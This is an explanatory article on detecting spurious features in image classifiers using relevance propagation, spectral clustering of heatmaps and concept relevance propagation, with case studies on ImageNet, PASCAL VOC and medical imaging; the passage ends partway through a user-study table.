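# Finding spurious features in image classifiers with concept-based attribution, before and after sparse autoencoders

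## Spurious features and what it takes to find one

Four image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, label pictures of bird feeders "hummingbird" even when no hummingbird is present. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) traced this mistake to the training photographs. About 15% of the hummingbird pictures show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

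The feeder is a spurious feature of the class "hummingbird". A spurious feature tends to accompany a class and helps predict it, but is not part of what the class is. The beak and the wings are core features because they belong to the object the class names. Researchers also call a spurious feature a spurious cue, a shortcut, or a Clever Hans feature, after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. Some spurious features come from the world and others from the way people collect pictures. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the examples of water, where waterbirds spend their time, and a photographer's signature that happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures in a dataset.

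### Why the distinction needs a person

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one without a causal link, but this definition does not settle which features a classifier should ignore. For example, the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so their correlation is spurious in this sense, yet someone could still predict the tide fairly well from the brightness. The example comes from *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024), which reviewed 287 papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious". Only 12 papers invoked causation. The usual grounds, often several in one paper, were that the correlation fails on new data (126 papers), is irrelevant to the task (104), does harm (80), or is not one that a person would use (53).

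All four depend on what the classifier is meant to do. ImageNet labels a photograph of an angler holding up a fish as "tench" and has no class for anglers, so the angler counts as spurious. Bell and Wang point out that the angler might describe the picture differently. Similarly, water behind a bird is spurious if the task is to sort birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to sort them by habitat.

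Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, reworded their definition of a spurious feature after asking crowd workers to sort the features of ImageNet classes. They first described it as a feature that could disappear without changing the label. Workers therefore marked "limbs" as spurious for dogs, since a dog is still recognisable with its limbs out of view. Under their final wording, a feature is core if it is part of the object, so limbs are core. This rule works for dogs but is harder to apply to an ImageNet class such as "lakeside", which names a place more than an object.

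### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers. A neural network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which uses weights learned in training to compute new numbers, called activations, from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional layer, each channel applies one small pattern-matcher at every position of the image, so its activations form a coarse map with high values where the pattern occurs and low values elsewhere.

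A unit is one neuron, or one channel of a convolutional layer, taken as it stands in the network. ResNet-50, a network that appears in many of these studies, averages each channel of its final convolutional layer over all positions. That leaves 2,048 units with one activation each. From these the last layer computes a logit for every class, the score that the network later turns into a probability:

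logit of class k = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈a₂₀₄₈ + b

Here a₁ is the activation of unit 1 on this image, w₁ is the weight that connects unit 1 to class k, and b is a constant for the class. The model predicts the class with the highest logit. Because the logit is a sum, we can read off how much each unit added to it. This doesn't work for units in earlier layers, because further layers of computation lie between them and the logit.

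A direction is a weighted combination of the units in one layer, such as 0.8 times unit 12 plus 0.6 times unit 500, and its activation on an image is that weighted sum. Directions matter because training does not force a network to give each visual property its own unit. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023), a survey of ways to find concepts in networks, divides the field accordingly into methods that explain single neurons and methods that explain whole layers.

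A heatmap shows how much each region of an image contributed to a class score or to a unit's activation. The simplest kind takes one channel's map before the averaging, rescales it from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to cover the photograph. It shows where the unit responded but not what it responded to. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, the highlighted region covers both a cougar and some wires. They identified the wires as the trigger only after altering the image to increase the unit's activation.

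### Encoded or relied on

A network encodes a cue if you can tell from its activations whether the cue is in the image. It relies on the cue if adding, removing or corrupting the cue changes its output. A network can encode a cue without relying on it.

Snow behind wolves is the textbook example of a spurious feature. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier to rely on it, using 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

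In a simplified example, a photograph shows a husky in snow, and the last layer has only two units. The "snow" unit has activation 4. The "pointed ears" unit has activation 3 and weight 1 for "wolf". The constant is 0, and the logit for "husky" is 5 with or without snow.

| Weight of the snow unit for "wolf" | "Wolf" logit with snow | "Wolf" logit without snow | Prediction with snow |
|---|---|---|---|
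| 0 | 0 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 3 | 0 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 | husky |
| 2 | 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11 | 2 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3 | wolf |

The snow unit is equally active in both versions, so both encode snow equally well, but only the version with weight 2 relies on it. A network whose snow unit has zero weight for "wolf" can still rely on snow. If that unit has a weight of −1 for "husky", the husky logit drops from 5 to 1, and the network predicts "wolf", whose logit is 3. Other units may also respond to snow.

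Real networks show the same gap. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, used Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They measured each network's accuracy on the combination of bird and background that it handled worst. A network trained on pictures where bird and background matched 95% of the time scored 73.8% on its worst combination, and 93.7% when plain grey replaced the backgrounds. When bird and background matched in every training picture, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. So the activations held good information about the birds, but the backgrounds outweighed it. Retraining only the last layer, on a small set in which bird and background were no longer correlated, removed much of the problem. ImageNet pretraining may well have helped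 these networks, but similar results appeared on other datasets without it.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, used 230,697 chest X-rays to compare how well patient characteristics can be read from the networks' activations with how much predictions of medical findings depend on them. They measured both with AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A simple classifier could read a patient's sex from the activations with an AUC of 0.942, but subtracting the part of the activations that varied linearly with sex lowered the AUC for predicting ten findings by less than 0.001 on average. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.774, but subtracting it lowered the AUC for the findings by more, 0.018. The subtraction was incomplete, since a more flexible network could still recover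 sex from what remained, and the authors present their measure as statistical dependence, not cause. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat the presence of a cue in the activations as proof that the classifier uses it.

### The four steps

Any method for finding a spurious feature in a trained classifier has to complete four steps, and it can fail at each.

1. Its candidates include the cue. The candidates may be units, directions, groups of heatmaps, or concepts on a list that somebody wrote. Neuhaus and colleagues found the bird feeder as a direction. When they inspected the five units that Singla and Feizi's procedure ranks highest for "hummingbird", in the robust network that those two had used, no feeder turned up.

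2. It shows that the classifier relies on the cue. One way is to add the cue to images that lack it and count how often the prediction switches to the associated class, as Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, did. Neuhaus and colleagues instead looked for real photographs that contain the cue and not the object. If the cue alone is enough to trigger the class, they call it harmful. They kept only photographs that classifiers got wrong, so their collection proves that the mistake happens and gives no rate for it.

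3. A person can recognise the cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network that told X-rays from a hospital's wards and its emergency department apart without a single error. They discovered only afterwards, by going through the images by hand, that the two departments used different manufacturers' machines and that one set of files had its colours inverted.

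4. Someone judges the cue to be spurious. A hospital tag on an X-ray of a hand has no clinical bearing on the patient's age, but it takes knowledge of the domain to say so.

How much of this work remains depends on what the investigator already suspects. Someone who suspects the hospital tag already has a candidate, can recognise it, and has judged it. To test whether the network uses this known cue, they only need to paste the tag onto some images and see whether the predictions change. Discovering an unknown cue takes all four steps. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a tag. If none of the X-rays she inspects has a tag, no heatmap can highlight one. A method may therefore confirm known cues reliably and still be of little use for discovering unknown ones, so success at confirmation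 should not count as evidence that it can discover them.

### Why test accuracy misses the cue

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on a test set, pictures they set aside at random before training. Random selection gives the test set the same cues as the training set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrate this in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* with a network that sorts stars from moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on test pictures with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the shapes swapped positions. It had learned to use location instead of shape, which no test with the original layout could have revealed. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning,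 Clever Hans* that the data developers use to choose between candidate models usually share the cue too, so the selection can favour the wrong model.

A spurious cue can even raise the test score. Zech and colleagues pooled chest X-rays from two hospital systems, one with pneumonia in 34.2% of its images and the other in 1.2%. Their network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two systems (the pooled test) and 0.815 on images from a third. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test. They then built training sets that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 on the third system's images. When almost all the cases came from one hospital, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the score on the third system's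 images fell to 0.641.

In this study, a heatmap highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The heatmap came from a network trained to tell the hospitals apart, so it shows that the token reveals which hospital an image came from. Later papers often cite the study for a pneumonia network that relied on the token, but the pneumonia network was a separate one. It may have used the token or any of the many other traces of the hospital, since most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify its source.

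Testing on outside data is better than relying on a random split. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* used outside data to expose networks that lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. But a drop in accuracy does not show which cue a network used, and a cue that is present everywhere causes no drop. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that had learned to detect tubes could do well at many hospitals and still miss collapsed lungs in newly arrived patients who don't have a tube yet.

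### Methods that look inside the network

- Network dissection (2017) compares the activation map of each unit with image regions that people have labelled, and names the unit after the concept that overlaps it best.
- Concept activation vectors (2018) are directions that researchers fit to separate images with a chosen concept from images without it, in order to test whether a class score rises along them.
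- Spectral relevance analysis (2019) clusters the heatmaps of many images, so that a recurring pattern, such as relevance on the source tag of horse photographs, forms a group of its own.
- Salient ImageNet (2021) is a dataset built on the judgements of crowd workers, who marked the most important units of a robust model, one trained to withstand small adversarial changes to its input, as core or spurious for each class.
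- Concept relevance propagation (2023) splits the heatmap of a prediction into separate heatmaps for individual units.
- Sparse autoencoders, which researchers began to apply to vision models around 2024, are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary.

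## Case reports: clustering heatmaps with spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They describe two spurious features that researchers found by studying heatmaps, a copyright tag on horse photographs and smooth strips around pictures of aeroplanes. Case reports like these each show that a cue exists in a particular dataset and, if the researchers also test it, that a particular model relies on it. We can't tell from a case report how many other cues the search missed, because nobody has a complete list of the cues in a real dataset.

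### Layer-wise relevance propagation

SpRAy starts with a heatmap for every image. One way to make a heatmap is to cover one patch of the image at a time and record how far the class score falls. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that the covering patch may introduce visual artefacts. The network also has to process the image again for every patch.

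Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, avoids both problems. It runs the network once and then works backwards from the class score, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. The rule for each step is:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i in the lower layer to unit j, usually the activation of i times the weight between them. The fraction is unit i's share of the total contribution to unit j. Unit i's relevance is the sum of this share times Rⱼ over all units j in the upper layer. Because the shares for each unit j add up to 1, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixel relevances add up to the class score.

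Suppose an image has three parts: a tag with activation 1, a mane with activation 2, and grass with activation 1. They feed two units, A and B.

| Unit | From the tag | From the mane | From the grass | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 × 0.5 = 1 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 |

The weight for "horse" is 2 from unit A and 0.5 from unit B, so the logit is 2 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 10. In the backward pass, A receives a relevance of 8 and B receives 2. The tag supplied three quarters of A's activation and none of B's, so the tag's relevance is ¾ × 8 = 6. The mane gets ¼ × 8 + ¾ × 2 = 3.5, and the grass gets ¼ × 2 = 0.5. The three relevances add up to 10, the same as the logit.

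Blanking out the tag in this example would lower the logit from 10 to 4, a drop equal to the tag's relevance. The two match because every step in the example is a sum. Real networks also contain other steps, such as replacing negative sums with zero, so a region's relevance can differ from the effect of removing it. A heatmap is therefore a good reason to suspect that a network relies on a region, but researchers still have to change the image to confirm it.

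Contributions can also be negative, so positive and negative ones may nearly cancel, which makes the denominator tiny and the shares very large. To limit this, one variant of the rule adds a small number to the denominator, and another normalizes the positive and negative contributions separately. In the resulting heatmaps, negative relevance marks regions that count against the class.

### From heatmaps to clusters

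Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, and a reader may miss a pattern that is clear only across many images. SpRAy sorts the heatmaps into groups before anyone reads them. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied it to one class at a time, as follows.

1. Compute a heatmap of the class score for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 × 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave similar results.
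3. Build a neighbour graph, in which every heatmap is a point with links to the few heatmaps that resemble it most.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph, and look for gaps between the smallest ones.
5. Divide the graph into clusters, and inspect the images and heatmaps in each.

The matrix in step 4 is the graph Laplacian, L = D − W. W lists the strength of the link between each pair of heatmaps, and D lists the total strength of each heatmap's links. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups with no links between them. For example, if four heatmaps form two pairs, with a link of strength 1 inside each pair and none between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2.

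Groups in real data are rarely so separate. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the two pairs, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. Only one is exactly zero, but the jump after the second, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of the matrix, which let them compare classes with different numbers of images.

### Horses and aeroplanes

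They used SpRAy to compare two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 classes. The first was a Fisher vector model, an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network. It summarises the edge patterns in small patches of the image and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The second was a convolutional network trained first on ImageNet and then on PASCAL VOC.

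The two models were almost equally good at finding horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above the rest, was 80.5% for the Fisher vector model and 81.6% for the network. But in the heatmaps, the network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's often lay on a source tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and researchers had used the dataset for years without noticing the tags.

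People first found the tag by reading individual heatmaps, so SpRAy did not discover it. SpRAy did recover it without anyone pointing it out. The Fisher vector model's horse heatmaps fell into four clusters:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in upright photographs
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in wide photographs

Neither the network's heatmaps nor the photographs themselves divided in this way. Their eigenvalues indicated a single connected group.

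Lapuschkin and colleagues edited images to confirm that the Fisher vector model relied on the tag. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the model no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector model predicted "horse". The green meadow around the car may have contributed, but the model did not make this mistake on the same picture without the tag. They chose these images as demonstrations, but the model also recognised a considerably larger share of the horses in test pictures with a tag than in those without one.

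Such a comparison would have been misleading for the hurdles. Both models found a larger share of the horses in pictures with hurdles, but only the Fisher vector model's heatmaps lay on the hurdles. The network's heatmaps lay on the horses and the riders' knees. Its better results are probably explained by the horse's pose, since pictures with hurdles tend to show a horse in mid-jump from the front.

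The neural network, by contrast, used the aeroplane cue. Its input had to be square, so the researchers padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For a plane in flight, this usually produces smooth strips of sky at the top and bottom. The researchers had gone through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used these strips. With SpRAy, they singled out the aeroplane class because of its unusually large eigengaps, and found a small cluster of heatmaps with relevance along the top and bottom borders.

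To test this cue, they made the photographs square in five other ways, and the average score for "aeroplane" fell each time. The drop was smaller with plain sky-blue strips than with cropping or randomly coloured strips, and largest with random noise. Noise might lower the score simply because it is unlike anything in the training pictures. Stronger evidence is that adding plain strips of a suitable colour to pictures without aeroplanes raised their "aeroplane" score. Still, most of the network's relevance was on the aeroplanes themselves, so the padding was a secondary cue.

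| Model | Class | Cue | How researchers found it | Evidence of reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | horse | source tag | reading heatmaps, later SpRAy | removing the tag, pasting it onto a car |
| Fisher vector | horse | hurdles | SpRAy | heatmaps, comparison of pictures with and without hurdles |
| Fisher vector | boat | water | reading heatmaps | weaker predictions without the background |
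| Neural network | aeroplane | smooth padding | SpRAy | changing the padding |

Three of the four cues belong to the Fisher vector model. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that the model's design encouraged it to use them. It summarizes eight overlapping regions of the image separately, so the linear classifier can give a corner or the bottom edge its own weights. The neural network had also been trained on many more kinds of animals and vehicles, from ImageNet, than the Fisher vector model had. The horse tag is good evidence that SpRAy can recover a cue, but it isn't an example of a neural network's mistake because it comes from the Fisher vector model.

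### From 20 classes to 1,000

ImageNet has too many classes for a person to compare their eigenvalues one by one. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020) ranks the classes automatically by how cleanly each class's heatmaps separate into clusters. The score is high when the clusters are compact and their centres are far apart. The paper applies this ranking to VGG-16, a convolutional network.

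They also tested whether a simpler search through the network's activations would be enough. In a dataset of small pictures, they added a grey square to 25% of the aeroplanes and trained a network on them along with the rest of the dataset. They then looked for outliers along the direction in which the activations for images labelled "aeroplane" varied most. This identified the pictures with a square no better than guessing. When they instead put the square on pictures of other things and labelled those "aeroplane", the same search found every one. A natural spurious feature is more like the first case, because it appears together with the real object. However, the search used only one direction, so other methods might still find such a feature in the activations.

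In ImageNet, the clusters of heatmaps led Anders and colleagues to a variety of artefacts:

- "Laptop" contained many near-copies of one computer-drawn laptop lid, with different pictures printed on it.
- "Garbage truck" had a watermark in the bottom left corner.
- "Carton" had Chinese characters across the middle and a second watermark at the bottom right, which also appeared in other classes.
- "Mountain bike" had a grey border with a watermark.
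- "Stole" had the heads of the mannequins that wore the garment.
- "Swimming trunks" had bare male torsos.

To measure how much the network relied on the artefacts, they first pasted them onto images that lacked them, using every validation image from 100 classes, and checked how often the network still gave the right answer. Jigsaw-piece outlines, an artefact of the "jigsaw puzzle" class, made accuracy collapse. Further training on images from all classes with the outlines added, so that the outlines no longer predicted one class, brought accuracy back to about 50%. The Chinese characters also had a clear effect. The watermark on the garbage trucks made little difference, even though its cluster was well separated and its relevance was high, so a cue can form a distinct cluster and still have little effect on predictions by itself.

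Their other check removed the artefact from the network's activations. They used images with and without it to fit a concept activation vector, a direction v of length 1, and then replaced the activations a of a layer with

a′ = a − (v·a − v·z) v

where z is the average of the activations on images without the artefact. This sets the activation of the direction to its usual value for clean images and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

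For the mannequin heads, adding the direction at an intermediate layer raised the average score for "stole" from 0.11 to 0.53, on a scale where each image's largest score has size 1. The score for the correct class fell from 0.91 to 0.48. Removing the direction brought the scores back to 0.11 and 0.87. This recovery is not surprising, since the experiment removed the same direction it had added, and it doesn't show that the direction stands for mannequin heads. To test that, Anders and colleagues compared heatmaps of real photographs before and after removing the direction. Relevance moved from the heads towards the garment, but they present only a few example images for each artefact.

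They repeated the procedure on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which colourful band-aids appear only next to melanocytic naevi (harmless moles). A network that relies on the band-aids could therefore mistake a cancer for a mole. Researchers already knew about this cue before using SpRAy, so the experiment is a test of the removal method. Adding the band-aid direction at a late layer raised the average probability of "naevus" from 0.51 to 0.94 and lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.97 to 0.11. Removing the direction nearly restored the original values. In the example images, relevance shifted from the band-aids to the moles.

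A fitted direction can respond to more than the intended cue. In a network that classified faces as male or female, the direction for shirt collars also responded to uncovered ears, which often appeared in the same pictures. If removing that direction changes a prediction, the collar may not be the only reason.

### Skull-stripping in Alzheimer's scans

Skull-stripping, a common step in preparing brain scans, deletes everything outside the brain. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied its effects in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*. They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They prepared the scans in eight ways, with or without the skull, and in greyscale or in black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. They trained the same kind of network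 on each version.

Average accuracy was 71.1% on the ordinary grey scans and 81.6% after skull-stripping. It stayed between 78.1% and 81.6% on black-and-white versions of the stripped scans, which had lost most of the contrast between grey and white matter. In the LRP heatmaps, relevance was concentrated along the outline of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that skull-stripping creates an artificial outline, which the network uses as a shortcut. They also applied spectral clustering to the heatmaps, but their main evidence comes from comparing accuracies and average heatmaps across the eight versions of the scans.

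The experiment is good evidence that the network relied on shape more than texture, but it is less clear that the shape is spurious. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and the researchers chose their thresholds to preserve signs of this shrinkage, so the outline could carry real information about the disease. Black-and-white scans that still included the skull reached 78.0% at the highest threshold, so much of the gain did not require skull-stripping, although thresholding also creates sharp edges. Relevance on the edge of the brain looks the same in a heatmap whether the network responds to shrinkage or to a trace of the software.

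### Cues that clustering can miss

SpRAy compares heatmaps cell by cell, so it works best for cues with a fixed position and shape, such as watermarks, borders and padding. Even the horse tag formed two clusters, presumably because it ended up in different places in upright and wide photographs. A cue that moves around the picture may form no cluster. Anders and colleagues partly solved this by clustering the relevance of units in intermediate layers, which depends less on exact position. The laptop lid and the mountain-bike border separated best in the pixel heatmaps, but "swimming trunks", the class with the torsos, separated best at an intermediate layer.

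A cue that appears in every image of a class is hard to detect for a different reason, since there are no images without it to form a contrasting group. The Fisher vector model's use of plain sky for "aeroplane" was nearly such a case. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see it by looking closely at the heatmaps, but the eigenvalues barely showed it. The same model used water for almost all boats, which produced only one or two loosely attached groups. An average heatmap for the whole class was more useful here because it showed relevance concentrated along the bottom of the image.

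A heatmap shows which pixels were relevant but not which of their features mattered, so relevance on a mannequin's head could reflect its shape, colour or smooth surface. Researchers often sum the relevance of each pixel's red, green and blue values, which hides a cue that consists of colour alone. Concept relevance propagation, the subject of the next section, can narrow down what the network responded to.

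Finally, a person has to interpret the clusters. For "swimming trunks", the two clusters that contributed most to the separation contained valid pictures of swimming trunks, and the cluster of torsos ranked third out of 32. The jigsaw outlines are harder to judge. Anders and colleagues treat them as an artefact because the same few outlines recur in the same places, but piece outlines are arguably part of what makes a picture a jigsaw puzzle.

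A search guided by the ranking of ImageNet classes can miss artefacts. Anders and colleagues inspected the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 random ones, and judged which contained artefacts. A higher score was a strong sign of an artefact among the top 20, but almost useless in the other two groups. Some of the lowest-scoring classes also contained artefacts.

To check more directly for misses, they used planted cues, training ten networks on handwritten digits and each time colouring 20% of the examples of one digit. The coloured examples separated clearly for six of the ten digits. Some of the other networks had barely learned the colour, so there was little to find. But the network trained with coloured eights often mistook other digits for an eight when they had the same colour, and this was not visible in its clusters. The network trained with coloured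 ones had clear clusters but relatively little confusion. A 2026 test of SpRAy, described in a later section, also used planted cues.

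## Case reports: tracing predictions through channels with concept relevance propagation

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) uses a network that estimates ages from photographs to show that a heatmap can locate the features behind a prediction without identifying them. The network put one face at 3 to 7 years, another at 25 to 32 and a third at over 60. All three heatmaps highlighted the eyes, but for different reasons. The child had large irises and round eyes, the young adult's eyebrows and the whites of the eyes were more visible, and the oldest person had wrinkled eyelids and pronounced tear sacs. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) splits the heatmap into a separate map for each channel. A companion technique, relevance maximisation, picks photographs that illustrate what each channel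 responds to.

### Splitting one heatmap into several

CRP uses the same rule as layer-wise relevance propagation but blocks part of the backward flow. For a single image, it works as follows.

1. Choose a class score, and carry relevance back from it to the layer of interest.
2. Add up the relevance of each channel over all positions, and rank the channels by this total.
3. Choose a channel, and set the relevance of every other channel in the layer to zero.
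4. Continue the backward pass to the pixels.

The relevance that unit j in the chosen layer passes to unit i below it is now:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) mⱼ Rⱼ

The only new term is mⱼ, which is 1 if unit j belongs to the chosen channel and 0 otherwise. The shares still add up to 1, so the pixel values in a channel's map add up to that channel's total from step 2. The maps of all the channels add up to the ordinary heatmap, apart from small corrections in some variants of the rule.

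In the horse example from the previous section, unit A received a relevance of 8 and unit B a relevance of 2. Masking one at a time gives two maps.

| Region | Ordinary heatmap | Map for A | Map for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| tag | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| mane | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| grass | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| total | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Suppose A responds to fine lines and B to brown texture. Then the mane's relevance of 3.5 consists of 2 for the lines of the hair and 1.5 for its colour, a split the ordinary heatmap can't show. The tag's lettering and the mane's hair both affect the logit through A, so deleting A to remove the tag's influence would also remove part of the mane's.

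Most predictions depend on few of a layer's channels. In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 channels, 100 accounted for 95% of the relevance in favour of the prediction, averaged over 250 ImageNet images. For confident predictions, switching off the 20 most relevant channels cut the network's output by 95%.

### Choosing example images by relevance

Researchers usually look at the images that activate a channel most to find out what it responds to. Relevance maximisation instead ranks images by how much relevance the channel receives for a class score, normally the score for the image's own class.

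The two rankings differ because later layers can cancel a strong activation. For example, a unit in the next layer might subtract channel 2's activation from channel 1's and replace negative results with zero.

| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Output of the next unit | Relevance of channel 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Ranking images by activation selects image P to illustrate channel 1, although the channel contributed nothing on that image. Relevance maximisation selects image Q. If the next unit's relevance on Q equals its output of 3, channel 1 receives 4/3 of that relevance, or 4, and channel 2 receives −1.

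The images that most activated channel 350 in the second-to-last convolutional layer of VGG-16 showed brightly coloured cars, bananas and artichokes. When the images were ranked by relevance instead, the top classes were "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile", mostly in grey. In the ambulance picture with the highest activation, 26 other channels in the layer were more relevant than channel 350, compared with only one in the alligator picture with the highest relevance.

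Achtibat and colleagues suggest looking at both the images that maximise a channel's relevance and those that maximise its activation. The first set shows how the network uses the channel on a particular dataset, while the second can reveal other things that activate it. In VGG-16, fewer than 30% of the example images were the same under the two rankings.

A channel's map and its example images can together correct a hasty reading of a heatmap. In a network that classified faces as male or female, the heatmap for one woman showed negative relevance on a bright yellow collar. The example images for the channels involved showed shirt collars of the kind that men often wear with a tie, which suggests that the network was responding to the type of collar rather than its colour.

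### A watermark shared by several classes

Achtibat and colleagues traced a spurious feature of this kind from a single ImageNet photograph labelled "safe". They used VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales the activations. The heatmap highlighted a horizontal band across the middle of the picture, which contained a faint watermark.

They took the tenth of the network's 13 convolutional layers and added up each channel's relevance inside the band. Six channels stood out, including channel 361. The images that most activated channel 361 showed thin white lines, such as spider webs and whiskers, while those selected by relevance maximisation mostly showed lettering.

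Next, they switched off the 20 channels with the most relevance inside the band, one after another. Confidence in "safe" fell, but the network could still recognise the safe without these channels, so the watermark contributed to the prediction but did not determine it. Even this modest effect may be an overestimate, because switching off a channel removes its response to the whole picture, not just to the watermark.

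They then looked for the classes in which channel 361 was most relevant and found similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers. These watermarks are hard to see, so people checking the dataset could easily have missed them. But for "puma" and "spider web", the same channel responded to the whiskers and the web. Deleting it would therefore damage the network's use of core features, so the paper recommends correcting one class at a time.

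The inverse search is the most useful part of this case because it led from one picture to classes that nobody had suspected. The evidence for those classes is limited to relevance scores, because the switching-off test covered only the safe class. The search also depended on a lucky choice of first picture, since someone who started with a picture of a safe without a watermark would have had no reason to look at channel 361.

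The network depended more heavily on a cue in the class "swimming trunks", the wearer's bare torso. For a photograph of a man standing in water, the five most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer of the ordinary VGG-16 responded to his upper body, skin and hair, and to the water, but none responded to the trunks. Switching off the channels most relevant on his skin quickly lowered the network's confidence. Anders and colleagues had already found the same cue in this class by clustering heatmaps.

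### Inserting and removing band-aids

Band-aids in the ISIC 2019 skin-lesion pictures were already a known cue, so they could serve as a test. Achtibat and colleagues trained VGG-16 on this dataset to 82% accuracy. For one picture with a yellow band-aid, the most relevant channel in the last convolutional layer, number 248, responded to colourful band-aids, and the most relevant channel in the first layer responded to yellow.

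To insert a band-aid, they copied activations from a picture that had one into 160 pictures that did not. They did this gradually:

Z(α) = Z + α M (Z′ − Z)

Z stands for the activations of the picture without a band-aid and Z′ for those of the picture with one. M is 1 at the positions the band-aid covers and 0 elsewhere. As α rises from 0 to 1, the activations at the covered positions change from their values in Z to their values in Z′.

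On average, insertion at the last convolutional layer raised the score for "naevus" more than that of any other class and lowered the score for melanoma the most. The relevance of channel 248 also increased. The opposite test used 25 pictures with band-aids and replaced the activations at the band-aids' positions with the average activations of a picture that showed only skin. The naevus score and the relevance of channel 248 both fell. Each test changed some individual predictions.

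These results are good evidence that the network relied on band-aids. The copied patch in the insertion test could cover part of the lesion, but the removal test avoids this problem by replacing only the band-aid. Both tests replace all 512 channels at the chosen positions, so they don't show that channel 248 in particular carries the band-aid cue.

### Can people use the explanations?

Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether CRP helps people without a technical background recognise a cue. They trained two versions of VGG-16. For the first, only pictures in 30 classes had a thick black border, so the network learned to rely on it. For the second, every picture had the border, so it did not help to predict any class. To check this, they cropped the border out of the pictures used in the study, and the class logit fell by 31.2% on average in the first network and by 0.3% in the second.

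They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods. Each participant saw explanations for 14 pictures, seven from each network, and judged whether the border had affected the prediction. Guessing would be 50% accurate.

| Method | Accuracy | Participants' confidence | Clarity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
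| CRP with example images | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
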